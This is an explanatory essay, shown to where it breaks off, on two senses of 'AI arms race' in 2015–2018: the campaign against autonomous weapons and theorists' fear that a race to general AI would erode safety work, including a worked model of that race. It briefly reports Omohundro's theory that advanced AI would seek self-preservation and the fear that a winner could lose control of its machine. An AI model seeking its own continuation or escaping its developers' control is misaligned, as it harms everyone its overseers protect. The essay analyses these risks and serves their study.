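# The autonomous weapons arms race and the race to general AI: two warnings in the debate of 2015 to 2018

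## What did "AI arms race" mean when the debate began?

An "AI arms race" is, loosely, a competition in artificial intelligence between rivals who each fear falling behind. Between 2015 and 2018, people used the phrase for very different dangers. Campaigners against military robots meant a contest between armed forces to build weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. Theorists of AI risk meant a contest to build the first machine as capable as a person in every area, in which the contestants skimp on safety to get there sooner. By 2017, officials and journalists often used the phrase more vaguely, for a competition between countries for the strongest AI research and industry. Writers seldom said which contest they meant.

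### Narrow AI and general AI

The AI of 2015 was narrow AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, writing in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2018, used the term for systems that do "deliberately constrained tasks", such as a program that plays the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but cannot drive a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Nobody had built it in 2015, and researchers disagreed about whether anyone ever would.

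Some people who expected AGI also expected it to go beyond the human level. AI research is an intellectual task, so an AGI could work on its successor, which could work on the next one, with each step coming faster than the last. These people called this an "intelligence explosion". Much of the fear of a race to AGI rests on this idea, because a small early lead could become an enormous one.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

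A weapon can be autonomous without having general intelligence. On 28 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute (2015) released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", where "engage" means attack. The signatories' example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain pre-defined criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

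This definition depends on who picks the target, not on how much of the flying the machine does. A cruise missile steers itself for hundreds of miles, but a person chooses its destination before launch. The American Predator drone that tracked a car full of al-Qaida suspects in 2002 navigated partly on its own, but pilots 7,000 miles away decided to fire. Human Rights Watch's *It's Time for a Binding, Absolute Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2017) treats such armed drones as a step towards greater autonomy in which a person still selects the target and fires.

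Some existing weapons were hard to classify as autonomous or not. The 2018 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence arms race* lists Israel's Harpy, a drone that flies over an area by itself, looks for radar installations that fit set criteria and destroys them. The Harpy seems to count as autonomous under the letter's wording, although it attacks equipment and the signatories were mostly worried about people. The same article describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun that can identify, track and destroy a moving target four kilometres away. It could in theory do so unaided, but its safeguards require a person's input before it fires. Whether such a gun is an autonomous weapon may depend on how its owner configures it, which makes it hard to cover in a treaty.

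Partly for this reason, campaigners framed their demand around the human rather than the machine. They asked for "meaningful human control", the standard that people must keep real control over the use of force. The word "meaningful" rules out a soldier approving whatever the screen proposes, too fast to think about it. According to *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, the University of Sheffield's account of the work of its roboticist Noel Sharkey, he used psychological theories of automatic and deliberate behaviour, and 60 years of data on people supervising machines, to recast autonomy as a question of how a human supervises a weapon. States never agreed in detail on what the standard requires.

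States discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, Sauer (2016) called the CCW the main venue of the debate, ahead of the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The CCW's members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so even one determined state can hold up the rest.

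### Three kinds of race

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to each other. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) describes arms races as "interactive competitions between rival states". An arms race has no set end point. At the peak of the Cold War, the United States and Russia held over 70,000 nuclear weapons, according to Conn's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2017), but neither had gained anything from them. Such a race ends when the rivals agree to stop or one of them can no longer keep up.

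A race to a goal ends when the first contestant reaches it and takes the prize, as when two laboratories seek the same patent. Coming a close second may be worth nothing, so each contestant is tempted to drop whatever slows it down. In the race to AGI, theorists feared that this would be the safety work, and Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this risk mathematically in 2013. The contest is now known as the AGI race, and it is the subject of the papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

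The third meaning, the leadership race, is competition between countries for the strongest AI research and industry. It fits neither pattern well. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that AI is not a weapon like a missile or a tank. He compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which countries use in every industry. The stakes can still be high. Scharre cites the industrial revolution, when Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head from 1830 to 1890 while Russia, slow to industrialise, added 7 per cent. By 1900 Europe made 62 per cent of the world's manufactured goods, and military power grew with industry. But Germany's growth did not cancel Britain's, and there was no single moment when one country won.

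People still called this an arms race. Mecklin (2019) argued in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, the introduction to an issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the comparison with the nuclear arms race was misleading because AI is many technologies and most of their uses are probably not military.

### The two institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in 2024. Its researchers studied events that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it, and advanced AI was one of their main concerns. Bostrom and Armstrong, two of the three theorists behind the 2013 model, worked there.

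The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which dates from 2014, is younger and more of a campaigning body. Its co-founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The institute describes its mission as steering transformative technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that the institute had helped organise the letter, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced to the press in Buenos Aires.

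The mission explains much of why people whose main worry was AGI put their effort into opposing armed quadcopters. Someone who ranks dangers by their possible size, rather than by the type of machine, would include both, and competition between governments makes both worse. The weapons were also much closer. The signatories thought deployment feasible "within years, not decades", while nobody could put a date on AGI.

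The same few people also appeared in both debates. Tallinn had co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk as well as FLI. Demis Hassabis, who signed the weapons letter, ran DeepMind, whose declared aim was to build general intelligence. Steve Omohundro, known for his theory that advanced AI systems would come to seek resources and self-preservation, told a newspaper in 2014 that an autonomous weapons arms race was "already taking place".

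But humanitarian organisations outside this circle had started the movement against autonomous weapons and built it over several years, and their concern was the laws of war.

### The phrase before 2015

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, began his public campaign in August 2007 with a *Guardian* column headlined "Robot wars are a reality". He made the argument more fully in *The grim reality of robots at war* (Sharkey, 2008), an article for the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group. At the time, over 4,000 robots were deployed in Iraq, and armies had started to arm them. South Korea and Israel had put armed robots on their borders, and the US Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015.

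Most of these machines were still extensions of a human fighter, and Sharkey thought they raised no more ethical difficulty than an ordinary air strike. He objected to the next step, a robot that decided for itself whom to kill. Such a robot would be outside the chain of command. It could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, and if a child in a war zone held out her ice cream to share it, the robot might take it for a weapon. It also had no way to measure whether the suffering it caused was disproportionate. When it killed the wrong person, it would be hard to say who was responsible.

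Near the end, he predicts an arms race for economic reasons that don't depend on who gets the technology first. Prices were falling and the technology was getting easier, so he foresaw "a robot arms race that will be difficult to stop", which would arrive piecemeal and with little warning.

Sharkey also feared the machines' lack of intelligence, describing them as "not bright enough to be called stupid". According to the Sheffield account, his earlier research supplied an argument against "strong AI", the idea that a machine could have a mind in the full sense. Two years into the campaign, Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reported that he was still warning that robots lacked the discrimination to be trusted with killing.

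Sharkey's sentence about an arms race among "the hi-tech nations" to build autonomous submarines, jets and tanks is from November 2017, though the Wikipedia article attributes it to him "as early as 2007". By November 2017 the debate had changed a good deal.

The other use of the phrase, also in a military setting, is in a footnote to the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion. Chalmers recalled discussing the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the American military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power would create it first. Chalmers wrote that one might even expect "an AI arms race at some point".

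The essayist Brian Tomasik quoted that footnote in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013), which he first wrote in December 2013 and revised until 2016. He started from the claim that governments would probably end up controlling the development of AGI. He did not think the armed forces of powerful countries would leave it in private hands, and he cited the Manhattan Project and the Space Race as evidence of what the US government could do when it tried. He allowed for exceptions, such as a sudden leap in AI before anyone noticed, or a developer who hid or moved to a friendlier country.

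If governments were building AI, hostility between them would make them readier to use it as a weapon and to cut corners on safety to improve their odds of winning. Tomasik believed that whoever built the first AGI could take over the world, "which makes building AI the ultimate arms race". Tomasik called this an arms race, but it is a race to reach a goal first, and the conclusion depends on the belief that the winner could take over the world. If the second country to build AGI could soon catch up with the first, winning would matter much less.

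He also discussed military robots, in a short separate section on "robot arms races". There he agreed that a race in drones and autonomous weapons was to some degree already under way, and suggested that robotics was a plausible place for AGI to emerge first, because a robot has to act effectively in the world. The essay therefore covered both dangers and a possible causal link between them. He quoted Mark Gubrud, a physicist and opponent of killer robots, on robotic armies controlled by AI systems "too complex for anyone to understand". Gubrud was also one of the first people known to have used the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security.

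Tomasik worried about the phrase too. A friend had told him that publicising the idea of an AI arms race might lead governments to take it seriously and start one earlier. Tomasik said his gut feeling was that the risk was small, because films had already made powerful AI familiar, and governments that thought about the problem decades ahead would have time to negotiate.

The signatories of the 2015 open letter said humanity had to choose "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". They meant a race to build autonomous weapons, and later in the letter they wrote "military AI arms race". But Chalmers had used the shorter phrase, "AI arms race", five years earlier for the race to general AI.

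### Chronology, 2013 to 2018

The dates of the meetings on autonomous weapons up to 2017 come from the Sheffield account and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). The dates of the 2017 national statements come from CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) and the Wikipedia article, which is also the source for Google.

- Late 2013: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman publish their model of a race to AGI, and Tomasik writes his essay.
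- November 2013: the CCW's member states decide to convene experts on autonomous weapons.
- 2014: FLI begins work, the CCW holds its first expert meeting, and Bostrom publishes his book *Superintelligence*.
- 28 July 2015: AI researchers release the open letter on autonomous weapons in Buenos Aires.
- December 2016: the CCW's member states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.
- Early 2017: FLI publishes a set of AI principles, one of them against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.
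- July 2017: China sets itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.
- 20 August 2017: 116 AI and robotics figures appeal to the UN over killer robots, as Varghese (2017), in *Bots on the ground*, reported.
- September 2017: Vladimir Putin says that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world".
- 13–17 November 2017: the Group of Governmental Experts meets for the first time.
- June 2018: Google reportedly tells staff that it will not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone video.
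- August 2018: a CCW meeting ends without consensus on binding restrictions, an outcome that Klare (2018), in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'*, attributes to the United States and Russia.

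## What did the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons warn of?

In April 2015, Stuart Russell spoke to the CCW's member states in Geneva as an AI expert. Until then, campaigners had mostly argued from the laws of war. Russell doubted that such arguments would move governments that distrusted each other's morals, so he tried to show that autonomous weapons would make their own countries less safe. He recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that the talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. He and his allies in AI research decided they needed more than PowerPoint presentations, and they launched the letter in July.

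### The signatories' argument

The letter is four paragraphs long, and its argument has four steps:

1. Armies could deploy autonomous weapons within years, if the law allowed it.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. The weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power will mass-produce them. They will then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.
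4. Governments should therefore ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

Most of the predicted harm appears in the third step. The signatories expected the weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the cheap Soviet rifle that fighters use all over the world. They thought the weapons would be ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of one ethnic group. In each case the weapon does what its owner wants, so the warning does not rely on malfunction. The letter never mentions AGI.

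Toby Walsh, who led the work on the letter, stressed that autonomous weapons could be dangerous without much intelligence. He told Conn in 2017 that armies would begin with "stupid AI", which could not tell combatants from civilians and could be hacked. So he feared weapons that fail as well as weapons that work and spread.

The signatories also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against their whole field. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, who had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. A researcher who refused to sign found this naive, arguing in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* that AI "was born tarnished" because Alan Turing had built his machine at Bletchley Park for military intelligence.

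More than 1,000 researchers had signed the letter by the day of its launch. The campaigners later counted 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981 worked in AI or robotics. By the time Russell looked back on it, the totals had reached 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak got most of the press attention, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) also lists Demis Hassabis with 21 of his staff at DeepMind, and more than 14 current and past presidents of professional bodies in AI and robotics. The signatures are good evidence that the field disliked the weapons, but weaker evidence for the forecast of a race, because that forecast is about how governments behave.

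### Could armies build them?

Estimates in 2015 of when autonomous weapons could arrive differed by decades. According to Russell, the arms-control community, including Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, said they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. His colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some autonomy was "probably achievable now" for certain scenarios.

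Russell himself argued that engineers already had all the parts for an autonomous weapon. They had quadcopters, software from self-driving cars that tracked people and vehicles on video, and robots that could map the inside of a building. Armed forces had already put missiles and machine guns on remotely piloted drones. A weapon also has an easier job than a self-driving car, which must not make mistakes. Russell reckoned that a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army, because the army can send three. If their failures are independent, all three will fail less than 1 per cent of the time.

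Events have mostly supported the signatories on this point. At the CCW in November 2017, the Russian ambassador told Russell that autonomous weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish manufacturer unveiled the Kargu, a small multicopter that carries explosives. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Kargus in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. Russell counts this as an autonomous attack, although the quoted words leave some doubt about how far the drones chose their own targets.

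Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign, objected that the weapons were not new, citing examples such as the Phalanx, a gun the Australian navy uses to defend its ships. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". Walsh replied in The Conversation, in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, that the signatories did not oppose defensive weapons, and that in any case governments can ban weapons that already exist. Anti-personnel mines were in use before the Ottawa Treaty prohibited them, and states have since destroyed 46 million.

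But the line between offensive and defensive weapons is not easy to draw, and the signatories did not try to draw it. Galliott had also argued that no robot can really kill without human intervention. Walsh replied with the example of the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas that, in automatic mode, will find and shoot people up to four kilometres away. The gun is a counterexample to Galliott's claim, but because it guards a border, its owner would presumably call it defensive, and a ban on offensive weapons might not cover it.

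### If anyone can build one, does a ban help?

The best-known reply came within days from Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He agreed with the signatories that autonomous weapons would be cheap and easy to make, but drew the opposite conclusion. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* summarises his reasoning. Chemical and biological weapons have barriers to entry, while designing a killer robot looks much like designing any other robot. Companies and armies both want quadcopters that fly for longer, carry more and need less supervision, and nobody is going to stop that research because everybody wants delivery drones.

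Walsh had partly anticipated this on the day of the launch, writing in The Conversation that a few lines of code would turn an autonomous car into a weapon. He thought a ban would restrain manufacturers and armies without restricting the underlying knowledge. His precedent was the UN protocol on blinding lasers, in force since 1998. Surgeons still correct eyesight with similar lasers, but no arms company sells blinding ones. He admitted that terrorists would ignore a ban, but said they would have to develop the weapons themselves and that armies could still use defensive technology against them.

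The disagreement depends a good deal on which attack one has in mind. If the fear is a handful of home-made drones, Ackerman seems right that a treaty would do little. Russell feared a much larger attack. He imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and an attacker could release them all at once because none would need a pilot. Making that many weapons requires factories, which governments can inspect and close. Blinding lasers are still an easier case than autonomous weapons, because a government that expects autonomous weapons to decide battles gives up far more by renouncing them.

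Russell thought that the low cost of autonomous weapons should itself persuade the strongest powers to support a ban. A country that already has the best armed forces loses most when everyone can afford the means of mass killing. In 1966 American biologists and chemists told President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. His successor, Richard Nixon, came to believe that they would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969.

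Ackerman's other argument was moral. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him as saying that robots could become at least as good as soldiers at identifying the enemy. Under rules of engagement, soldiers consider whether a target has a weapon, is pointing it at them or has fired it, and he thought sensors could check each of these. He compared the robots to self-driving cars, which need not be perfect to be worth having. If a car is even 5 per cent more likely to keep you safe than your own driving, he argued, you should let it drive. And if armed robots could reduce casualties, he asked, "aren't we then ethically obligated to develop them?"

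A roboticist made a similar case in the counterpoint in *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. The roboticist opposed all killing, but found the toll of civilian deaths at the time "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and thought research on ethical military robots could lower it.

This argument is strongest for an army that wants to obey the law, but the signatories were worried about owners who do not. A robot that reliably tells one kind of person from another can help a law-abiding army spare civilians, but it can also help someone planning ethnic cleansing find victims. The *Vice* article, though friendly to Ackerman, concedes that the technology protects civilians only if the programmers and commanders care about them. Russell added that the argument assumes people will use autonomous weapons much as they now use drones. If they use them more often,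 against other targets and with other goals, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves.

Ackerman also thought it a mistake to blame the technology for what people do with it. The *Gizmodo* writer asked Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, about this. Lin answered that one cannot always separate a technology from its use, because nuclear weapons have no morally defensible use. He was not sure that killer robots were like that. He was sympathetic to a ban but found it hard to imagine one working, since almost any AI research could end up being used in war.

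Russell, Tegmark and Walsh wrote a joint reply to Ackerman. The *Gizmodo* writer, who had also signed the letter, replied too, but strayed a long way from what it said. He rightly pointed out that the signatories wanted to ban only weapons beyond meaningful human control. He then described a future in which AI systems of "greater-than-human intelligence" try to outwit each other while humans watch from the sidelines, and said this was exactly the arms race the signatories wanted to avoid. The letter does not discuss superhuman machines. When Galliott suggested that sentient robots were the real worry, Walsh replied that the call for a ban did not depend on robots ever becoming sentient.

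### Why one army's robots would lead to another's

The signatories asserted that an arms race would follow if one major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, but they didn't argue for this claim. One of the letter's drafters did so the next month in Defense One, arguing that states care about relative gains, meaning they judge a technology by whether it leaves them ahead of or behind their rivals. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, had just said that losing too much technical superiority would "undermine our conventional deterrence". Rivals reason the same way, so if the United States became able to fight with swarms of cheap unmanned systems, they would want them too. The drafter added that arms races make disputes between rivals more frequent and more likely to escalate.

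Such a race can start without anyone behaving badly. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Conn that he expected each side to deny that it was racing. Each would say that it was only making its own weapons more accurate, and that there would be no race if the other side relaxed. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term that goes back to John Herz in 1950. Robert Jervis defined it in 1978 as a situation in which many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. When the others respond, the first state may end up poorer and no safer than before.

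Paul Scharre of CNAS, however, cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that some states are right to arm even when they know their rivals will respond. Making a rival less secure may also deter it. So the harm depends on how strongly each side reacts, which a simple mathematical model can describe.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to write equations for the causes of war while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in this form:

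dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their growth rates. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure "fatigue", which is how much the expense of a country's own arms slows its further arming. The constants g and h are grievances, which drive a country to arm whatever the other one does.

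The two countries settle at a stable level if ab is greater than kl. If the first country acquires one extra unit of arms and keeps it, the second will settle l/b units higher than before, which will lead the first to want another (k/a) × (l/b) units. Each round of reaction is smaller than the last if that number is below 1, so the process dies out, and bigger if it is above 1.

Take two identical countries with a = b = g = h = 1. When both have stopped arming, kx − x + 1 = 0, so x = 1/(1 − k). If k = l = 0.5, both settle at 2. If k = l = 0.9, they still settle, but at 10. If k = l = 1.2, the formula gives −5, a level that two countries starting from nothing and arming can never reach, and their arms grow without limit. Starting from zero, each country's arms develop as follows:

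| Time | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 0.9 | k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 268 |

If autonomous weapons are cheap, as the signatories claimed, they put less of a drag on further arming, so a and b in the model are smaller. If a and b fall from 1 to 0.4, the two countries with k = l = 0.5, which had settled at 2, will race without limit, although neither has become more hostile or more nervous. The stigma that Walsh hoped a treaty would attach to the weapons would raise a and b again. Simply destroying the weapons would not be enough, because if both countries disarm completely but keep their grievances, then dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, and they begin to arm again.

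Richardson also noticed that two countries can race without aggressive intentions. Even if g and h are both negative, so that each side is content, arms will grow without limit when kl exceeds ab and the initial stocks are large enough. He suspected that much of what people blame as aggression "is really only defensiveness". Both of Weld's governments could therefore be telling the truth when they say they aren't racing.

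Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduce his figures for the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. These rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, with annual increases of about 3, 5, 11 and 21 per cent. When he plotted each year's increase against the level of spending, the points lay almost on a straight line. The slope implied that k exceeded a by about 0.73 a year, which puts the two alliances well inside the unstable region.

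That fit uses only four data points, and later work has found less support for the equations. Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this kind in military spending. India and Pakistan fit the pattern better than most, but it seems to have broken down after 1997, about when both became nuclear powers. Exponential growth can also come from within each country, for example from its arms industry, without any reaction to the rival. Richardson himself said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

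"Virtually inevitable" therefore seems too strong. A race is likely if the weapons are cheap and governments react sharply to each other, and there were decent reasons in 2015 to expect both. But in the same model, governments that react slightly less sharply settle on a fixed stock of weapons, and real governments can also stop and think.

### Was it an arms race?

The researcher who refused to sign thought the question came too late, because the "global AI arms race" had begun in the 1940s and never stopped. Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no such arms race. He used the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race by abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once. The growth must come from the competition and not from domestic causes, and the countries must have comparable capabilities and closely linked defence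 policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent and sometimes 20 to 25.

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about capabilities and policy, but he thought that AI did not meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government had found $5 billion for AI research and development in the 2020 US defence budget, roughly 0.7 per cent of more than $700 billion. Most investment in AI was private, and most of that had nothing to do with weapons.

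This is persuasive evidence that AI spending was small, but Wallace asked how fast it was growing, and 0.7 per cent is the share for a single year. AI could have been a tiny part of the budget and still have been doubling annually. Scharre acknowledged that the total is also uncertain, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships. Conn had reported that the Pentagon asked for $12–15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in its 2017 budget, two or three times the later Bloomberg figure. The two counts probably cover different things.

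American plans have since become much larger. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reported that the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal year 2027, compared with $225.9 million the year before. But a Pentagon official explained that the request brings "all unmanned efforts" together for the first time, so much of this more than two-hundredfold increase may come from relabelling existing spending. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, the total includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". Many of the drones may also have human pilots, which would put them outside the letter's definition.

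Wallace's test applies to military spending as a whole, where the change is harder to explain away. According to Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones*, the administration sought about $1.5 trillion for national defence in 2027, over 40 per cent more than the year before. This was only a request, but if Congress agreed, the increase would be far above Wallace's threshold. In October 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was asking for about $50 billion more for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

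Even a 40 per cent rise would not prove that there is an AI arms race. Unmanned systems account for less than 4 per cent of the $1.5 trillion, so AI is not driving the total. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies higher spending partly by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the sort of cause Wallace had in mind, and partly by the low munitions stocks that American operations in 2026 had exposed. The committee noted that its recommendation, a record in real terms, came to 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average. Wallace's definition also requires at least two countries. One could reasonably call the increase the American half of an arms race, but calling it an AI arms race would require showing that rivals' AI is the reason for it.

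Scharre agreed that military competition in AI was dangerous, but he thought "security dilemma" described it better than "arms race". His first worry was that machines react faster than people, so an army that automates its decisions pressures its rivals to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Work asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre compared this to high-frequency trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but nobody has the authority to halt a war in this way. Commanders on all sides could lose control of the fighting without any of them gaining an advantage.

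He also worried that armed forces would field AI before testing it properly. They accept accidents more readily than most institutions do, and they sometimes hurry. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during its development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

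## What race did theorists of AI risk fear?

The Osprey's managers cut tests to save time, and the people on board suffered the consequences. Theorists of AI risk feared that AGI developers, even those with good intentions, would hurry in the same way, but that a failure would harm everyone, including the developers and their rivals.

### Why coming first seemed worth the risk

The argument starts from how much the winner of the race could gain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether the first AGI would bring such a lead depends mainly on how fast it improves. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If machines take thirty years to go from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it, the second project will stay six months behind, and other countries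 will have plenty of time to copy, steal or bargain. If machines take a week, the first project will finish months before the second one starts.

Making sure that an AGI does what its builders want takes time, so a team that expects AGI to develop quickly is tempted to check a little less. Its rival reasons the same way and also checks less. Neither team is any closer to winning, but whichever wins is more likely to lose control of its machine. Both would be better off if both were careful, but a team that is careful alone will probably lose the race.

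Bostrom called this a race dynamic, which exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the other project does not exist. His example was the atomic bomb, which the Allies hurried to build because they wrongly thought Germany was close to having one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

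The physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and he privately urged the American government to wait for more calculations. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but some of the worry remained until after the first test in 1945. The theorists feared that AGI developers under similar pressure would skip such calculations.

### The 2013 model

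Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. It has six rules:

1. There are n teams, and each wants to build the first AGI.
2. Each team has a capability c, a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
3. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
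4. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
5. The winner's AGI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
6. If the AGI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team gains exactly one point by dropping every precaution, which seldom changes the result if μ is 10. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes them all.

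Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. They considered teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own (no information), teams that know only their own (private information), and teams that know everyone's (public information).

With no information, all the teams are in the same position. They therefore choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

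- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Winning is worth s to the team, because its AGI works with probability s. Losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the extra chance of winning is worth ε × es/μ.
- But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AGI is now less likely to work, by ε. This costs ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

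s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, μ = 1.5 and e = 1, s is 0.75 and the risk is 25 per cent. If both teams start at complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it will win 56 per cent of the time and its payoff will rise to 0.51. The other team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.75. Each then has a payoff of 0.375, a quarter less than at the start, although neither made a mistake.

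With private information, a team of capability x chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1 (complete safety), so weaker teams take fewer precautions. In the two-team example, s = x/2. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent.

With public information, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has to lower its own safety to s − Δ to draw level. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be as safe as Δ/e. If it were any safer, the second team would try to overtake it.

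With μ = 1.5, these rules give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0% | 16% | 3% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, though more teams don't always do so. When information is private and μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

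### Why would ignorance be safer?

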